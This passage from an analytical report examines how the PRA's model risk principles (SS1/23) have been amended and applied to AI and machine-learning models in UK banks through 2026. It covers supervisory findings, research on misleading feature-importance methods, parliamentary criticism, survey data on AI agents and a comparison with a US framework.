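Suppose a model forecasts £100 million of loan losses and recalibrates once a month. The bank reviews any change of more than 5%. Each update raises the forecast by 1%, so a bank that compares each month only with the month before will never start a review. After a year, though, the forecast is:

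£100 million × 1.01¹² ≈ £112.7 million

Together, the twelve small updates raise the forecast by about 12.7%. If the bank instead compares each forecast with the last version it tested, the change passes 5% in the fifth month, when the forecast reaches £105.1 million. The bank then tests the model and uses that version as the new baseline, and the change passes 5% again in the tenth month. The bank catches the drift with two reviews in the year, rather than the twelve rounds of tests the draft would have required. If the updates had alternated between rises and falls of 1%, the forecast would have ended the year at about £99.9 million and triggered no review.

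The 5% threshold is an illustration, since the PRA did not set one. A bank also has to decide what to measure. A credit model could raise its default estimates for self-employed borrowers by 10% and lower those for employees enough to leave total losses unchanged. A threshold on total losses would not detect this change.

The IFoA's *PRA Consultation Paper 6/22* (2022) favoured frequent review of machine-learning models, on the grounds that their algorithms change constantly. Some do, but many stay fixed until a bank retrains them. For these, the PRA's test of material change is adequate, provided that the bank also monitors their performance in case conditions change.

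### Adjustments, exceptions and audit committees

Respondents generally welcomed the expectations on post-model adjustments. Some worried that heavy procedures would discourage banks from making adjustments they needed. The PRA accepted this concern and removed several passages. Under Principle 3.4(f) of the draft, plans to fix a model's limitations would have had to reduce reliance on adjustments over time. The final version provides for plans to address the limitations but leaves out that aim.

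The PRA also shortened Principle 5.1. A bank's documents no longer need to cover how it will look for improvements to the model or when it will adopt new data and techniques. Reviewers no longer need to consider stress tests, comparisons with actual outcomes and similar checks for adjustments that recur. This last cut is hard to defend, because adjustments had swung widely during the pandemic and comparing them with actual losses is the obvious way to find out whether they helped. SS1/23 still provides for an analysis of why each adjustment is necessary, and for banks to consider whether repeated adjustments point to a faulty model.

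Respondents also asked how these adjustments differ from those in Principle 3. The PRA replied that the difference is whether a bank can foresee the need. If developers know that a mortgage model ignores flood damage and plan a yearly addition for it, validators should check the addition along with the model. If managers add £2 million after an unexpected flood, there may be no time for full validation, but an independent reviewer chosen by the bank should still review the decision.

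A bank makes an exception when it uses a model without approval, outside its intended purpose or despite persistently poor results. Under the draft's Principle 5.3(b), the bank was to restrict a model's use whenever staff escalated an exception. Respondents objected that restrictions are not always appropriate. A bank whose capital model begins to fail, for example, still has to calculate its capital the next day. The PRA deleted that clause, along with clauses on who must notify whom and on continuing review by internal audit. It kept the expectation that the bank promptly tell the people concerned. Under Principle 5.2, the bank should still consider restrictions when a model has significant faults.

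The PRA made a smaller change on financial reporting. Under the draft, a bank would report to its audit committee at least once a year on how well it managed the risk of models used in its accounts. One respondent asked whether this created new duties for the committee. Under the final statement, such a report need only be available to the committee, and the PRA confirmed that its rules for audit committees had not changed. ICAEW had also raised the concern that external auditors would have to do more work than auditing standards require, and the PRA assured auditors that it did not intend this.

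### What the PRA's summary left out

PS6/23 does not name its respondents, but the published responses from the Building Societies Association, ICAEW and the IFoA allow a partial check of the PRA's summary. The PRA's account of the auditors' views closely matches ICAEW's letter. But none of the three bodies is a bank, so their letters cannot show how fairly the PRA summarised the banks' complaints.

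Most of the omitted requests were for stronger principles. ICAEW wanted internal auditors to assess separately whether a framework is well designed and whether it works in practice, but the PRA did not change that provision. The IFoA asked for more on culture, how models are specified and the expert judgement involved in choosing one. It also wanted the framework extended to insurers, which the PRA had said in CP6/22 it would consider later.

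The IFoA was particularly concerned about events that could plausibly happen but do not appear in a model's data, such as a long fall in house prices like Japan's after 1990. The PRA did not discuss this in PS6/23, but it added a relevant footnote to SS1/23, which defines a model's operating boundaries as the range of data used to estimate it and tells banks to assume that model risk increases beyond that range. If house prices never fell by more than 20% in a mortgage model's data, its forecast for a 35% fall deserves less trust. The PRA did not list the footnote among its main changes or explain the addition.

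## How the policy has been applied to AI since May 2024

The PRA planned to review a sample of firms in the year after SS1/23 took effect in May 2024. Its public findings on AI come from a 2025 review of how banks govern AI and machine learning. The PRA did not say how many banks that review covered or whether it was part of the planned one, so outsiders cannot tell how typical the failings it found were.

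The PRA held roundtables with chief risk officers from 21 firms on 20 and 22 October 2025 (PRA, 2025). It presented its findings and left most of each session for discussion. It asked whether banks' existing policies were sufficient for AI and what further guidance they needed.

### What the PRA found in banks' AI models

Some banks had not followed their own policies on tiering, according to *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the PRA's slides for its roundtable meetings. For example, a bank's policy might rate every AI model as at least medium complexity while its inventory listed its AI models as low complexity. Such models may then get too little validation, and the board gets an incomplete picture of the bank's total model risk.

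The PRA also warned against judging each model alone. A bank might use the same machine-learning technique to score loans in 15 countries, with £200 million of loans in each. No single model looks important, but a flaw in the technique could affect £3 billion of lending.

In the slides, the PRA called explainability and interpretability "key factors" in a model's complexity. SS1/23 says only that banks "may" consider them, but supervisors will probably question a bank that leaves them out.

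Banks often said a model's tier determined how frequently they monitored it, but their policies generally set no numerical limits. The PRA thought banks were not monitoring AI models often enough. It gave six months as an example of an interval that may be too long for a model that recalibrates itself. A model that updates daily would change about 180 times between checks. The PRA did not propose a better interval, just as it had refused in 2023 to set a minimum frequency for validation.

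Its concerns about testing were more technical. Machine-learning models are prone to overfitting, or learning accidental features of the data as if they were lasting patterns. Developers usually guard against this by holding back some of the data for testing. For example, a lender with records of 100,000 loans, all made in branches, might want to score online applicants. If it trains a model on 80,000 of the loans and tests it on the other 20,000, the model may pass easily and still fail online, because neither set contains an online applicant.

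The PRA added that banks often test models on clean, carefully prepared data, then use them where data are noisy or where people try to deceive them. For example, a fraud model can perform well on past cases that investigators have corrected and labelled, but worse on live payments, where details may be missing and criminals may change their methods.

As remedies, the PRA suggested that banks could decide how much risk they will accept from an AI model before deploying it, and set measurable triggers for validating it again. They could also keep a running total of small changes, so that a model does not drift far from the version they approved. It said banks should also compare a complex model with simpler techniques, which may be more reliable when the gain in performance is small.

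Because an AI model can deteriorate abruptly, the PRA also raised the idea of approving a fallback model in advance and, in extreme cases, having a "kill switch". Suppose a fraud model catches 90% of known fraud when validators approve it. The bank might validate it again if the rate falls below 85%, and switch to an older model, already approved as the fallback, if it falls below 75%. Without an approved fallback, the bank might have to keep using the failing model or go without one.

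Most of this advice applies existing principles and adds no new expectations. The slides are good evidence of what supervisors worry about, but the PRA gave no counts and named no firms.

The consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) reported similar gaps after a meeting on 9 October with heads of model risk management from 10 banks and building societies. The participants discussed weaknesses in inventories, monitoring and validation, and their progress towards full compliance with SS1/23. This suggests some firms were still not fully compliant 17 months after the statement took effect. The evidence is weak because the group was small and anonymous, and Oliver Wyman advises banks on these problems.

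### The test of feature-importance methods

Banks often explain a machine-learning model by estimating how much each input contributes to its predictions. The PRA warned at the roundtables that the usual methods are likely to mislead when inputs are correlated. It cited forthcoming work by two Bank of England researchers, who published it on the Bank's staff blog on 11 June 2026. Posts there give their authors' views, not necessarily the Bank's.

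Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, tested four methods:

- SHAP averages an input's contribution over all possible combinations of inputs.
- LIME fits a simple model around a single prediction to explain it.
- A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction moves as one input varies.
- Permutation importance shuffles one input's values among the records and measures how much accuracy the model loses.

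The researchers generated two artificial data sets, each with 50,000 records and 50 inputs. The outcome in both was a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, so they knew each input's true importance. The inputs were independent in one data set and correlated in the other, though most of the correlations were weak, with a median size of about 0.2.

The researchers trained four models on each data set: a linear regression, two models that combine many decision trees, and a neural network. They then compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true ranking, using a score that runs from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order, and ran the exercise 500 times. The scores were close to 1 when the inputs were independent, but the median scores typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when the inputs were correlated, and some runs scored below zero. In many runs, one of the three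 most important inputs fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

Suppose, for example, that two things drive defaults on a lender's loans: the monthly repayment, with a weight of 4, and missed bills, with a weight of 3. Loan size has no effect of its own, but it moves almost exactly in line with the repayment. All three inputs are on the same scale.

| Input | True weight | Weight in the fitted model |
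|---|---|---|
| Monthly repayment | 4 | 2 |
| Missed bills | 3 | 3 |
| Size of loan | 0 | 2 |

The fitted model predicts defaults almost perfectly, because the repayment and loan size still have a combined weight of 4. But a ranking of its inputs puts missed bills first and makes an irrelevant input look as important as the repayment.

The methods can also create impossible cases. For example, permutation importance might pair a £300,000 loan with a monthly repayment of £40. The model was not trained on such loans, so its prediction is close to a guess, yet the result still counts as evidence of the input's importance.

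Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the process that generated the data, not with what each model had learned. This limitation matters for banks because a method can describe a model correctly and still score poorly if the model relies on the wrong inputs, as in the table.

An example in the PRA's slides suggests that this happened. For the linear regression, the top ten inputs from each of the four methods included eight or nine of the true top ten. For the neural network, each method's top ten included only four of the true top ten, and one of the other six actually ranked 46th. All four methods gave the same ten inputs for the neural network, though in different orders. The methods may have correctly identified the inputs the network used, but their agreement does not prove it, because they could share the same error.

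A bank therefore has to be clear about whether it wants to know which inputs a model uses or what causes customers to default. These methods may give a rough idea of the inputs, but they are a poor guide to the causes. A validator who approves a model because its top inputs look sensible could be relying on a misleading explanation of it.

The same problem makes discrimination harder to trace. The researchers cite the Apple Card in 2019, when women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although sex was not an input. If several correlated inputs together stand in for sex, a ranking of individual inputs may not reveal this.

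Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related inputs and reporting the importance of each group. In the example, the repayment and the size of the loan would form one group with the correct weight of 4. They also suggest structured "what if" tests, which change inputs to see how the output responds. Some versions of SHAP allow for correlation, but they need a lot of computing power. They also need either a good estimate of how all the inputs vary together or a map of cause and effect that most projects lack.

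### The amendments of April 2026

In April 2026, the PRA amended SS1/23 and SS3/18, its older statement on stress testing. Neither amendment mentions AI. Internal model firms now assess their stress-testing models against SS1/23, which ended the overlap between the two statements. They still report the findings in the documents that justify their capital to the PRA. The PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation 2026* (2026) gives two dates for this change, 16 April for the new assessments and 23 April for the amendment as a whole.

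The other amendment makes clear that meeting SS1/23 is not a condition for permission to use an internal model. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) gives a bank 12 months to comply, starting from its first permission. A bank that gets permission on 1 July 2026 has until 1 July 2027, and can meanwhile calculate its capital with the approved model. The bank therefore does not have to build a framework for all its models before it knows whether it will get permission. But it may be using many AI models during that year without full controls. The PRA appears not to have revised SS1/23 again by early December 2026.

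### Whether general principles suffice for newer AI

Banks have mostly supported the PRA's decision not to write separate rules for AI. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three further meetings in late 2025, two with banks and one with insurers. Most participants saw no need yet for detailed guidance or rules on AI, and several called SS1/23 pragmatic. Their support is unsurprising, since new rules would bring new costs, but they had some reservations.

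Several participants said that their usual approach to validation would not be sustainable as banks adopted more generative and agentic AI. Validators traditionally try to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. For a credit-scoring model with 20 inputs, they can examine the method and later compare the model's predictions with defaults. An AI agent that handles complaints might read an email, search the customer's records, draft a reply and issue a refund. It may take different steps the next time it receives the same complaint, so validators cannot trace a fixed path from input to output.

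These participants wanted more emphasis on testing results, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. A bank could run the complaints agent on 1,000 past cases and count the wrong refunds. It could also cap refunds at £100 each and 500 a day, which would limit the loss to £50,000 a day however badly the agent behaved. Both measures fit within SS1/23, which already covers performance testing and restrictions on use. It is less clear how validators would review the agent's "theory and design", as the PRA also expects.

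Agentic AI also weakens a common safeguard, the "human in the loop" who approves what a system does. An employee who had to approve 500 refunds in an eight-hour day would have less than a minute for each. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that in May 2026 executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. SS1/23 provides for an accountable senior manager, but that person still needs a reliable way to find out what the agents are doing.

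### MPs' criticism and the Bank's reply

MPs were much less satisfied than the banks. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January after an inquiry. It criticised all three for waiting to see what happened and concluded that they "are not doing enough to manage the risks" (Jones, 2026, *Financial services exposed to 'serious harm' from AI risks*).

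The committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that automated systems might cause. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), the committee also wanted FCA guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on how well senior managers must understand their AI systems.

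Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the "wait and see" charge on 1 April. In her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), she pointed to SS1/23 and the Bank's regular work with firms. She said the Bank was building AI scenarios into its wider stress testing, but did not commit to a separate AI test. She reported that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in ways that threatened the whole system. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly, and had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

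The two sides were partly discussing different risks. Even excellent validation of each bank's models would not show what happens if many banks' trading agents sell at once. The Bank is studying this kind of herding through simulations with authorities abroad, which supports the committee's view that model risk management alone is not enough.

The committee also asked the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties", whose resilience regulators can oversee directly. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury has since designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Direct oversight was due to begin on 13 July 2026. It should help if a provider's service fails, but banks remain responsible for checking the AI they buy.

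On the day Breeden replied to the committee, she and Sam Woods, the PRA's chief executive, also wrote to three government ministers, who had asked for a plan to enable safe innovation in AI. Breeden and Woods (2026) said that the PRA intended to build on the model risk principles during 2026, using what it had learned about good practice from supervising and talking to firms. They did not say whether this would mean new guidance, a set of examples or an amendment to SS1/23.

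### How far AI had spread by October 2026

The Bank and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in finance, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. The 196 respondents included insurers and other firms outside the scope of SS1/23. Of all respondents, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024, although differences between the samples make the comparison uncertain. Generative AI accounted for 56% of the systems that firms reported, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

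Of the 105 firms that completed the full version of the survey, 80% said they had deployed AI agents. Most kept them under close control. The categories in the table overlap because a firm can use several kinds of agent.

| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
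| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. No more than 9% of firms used AI agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as making trades or starting payments. These figures support the Bank's view that agents did not yet pose a serious risk to the whole system. The figures on controls are less reassuring. DIGIT notes that 94% of firms had firm-wide policies on AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. The PRA had found a similar gap between policy and practice in banks' inventories a year earlier.

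Vendors' models were a particular problem. Wraight reports that 54% of respondents chose applying model risk principles to these models as a difficulty in governing AI. Only 24% said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they built, and 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Yet outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material.

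This is probably the strongest evidence that banks need more guidance. SS1/23 expects banks to validate models to their own standards. A vendor's assurance is a poor substitute, especially for a language model that the vendor can update without the bank's involvement. A bank can at least test each new version on its own cases, but the PRA has not said when such tests would be enough.

### The American framework and the PRA's promised work

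The US regulator of national banks took a different approach in late 2026, with a separate framework for its examiners. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, but the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which US model risk guidance leaves out. The framework describes 16 areas for examiners to consider, including permitted uses, human oversight, testing and vendors. Banks do not have to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and the regulator expects to update the framework often.

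The American framework differs from SS1/23 mainly in how a bank might rank its systems. The PRA's tiers depend on a model's materiality and complexity. The American framework puts more weight on the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore rank above a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

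The American approach is a better way to rank agents. Under SS1/23, a simple agent that follows fixed rules would probably not count as a model, even if it could move customers' money. Other controls would still apply, but the bank might leave the agent out of its model inventory. The weakness of the American approach is that examiners get a list of considerations rather than firm standards, so they could treat two banks quite differently.

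The FCA has published more on newer AI than the PRA has. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), released in October, gives examples of good and poor practice. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), released in November, sets out the FCA's expectations for AI agents. Neither replaces PRA guidance on model risk.

As of early December, the PRA does not appear to have published the work it promised for 2026. Its October 2025 slides give banks some detail on applying SS1/23 to AI, but they cover machine learning in general and do not mention generative or agentic systems.
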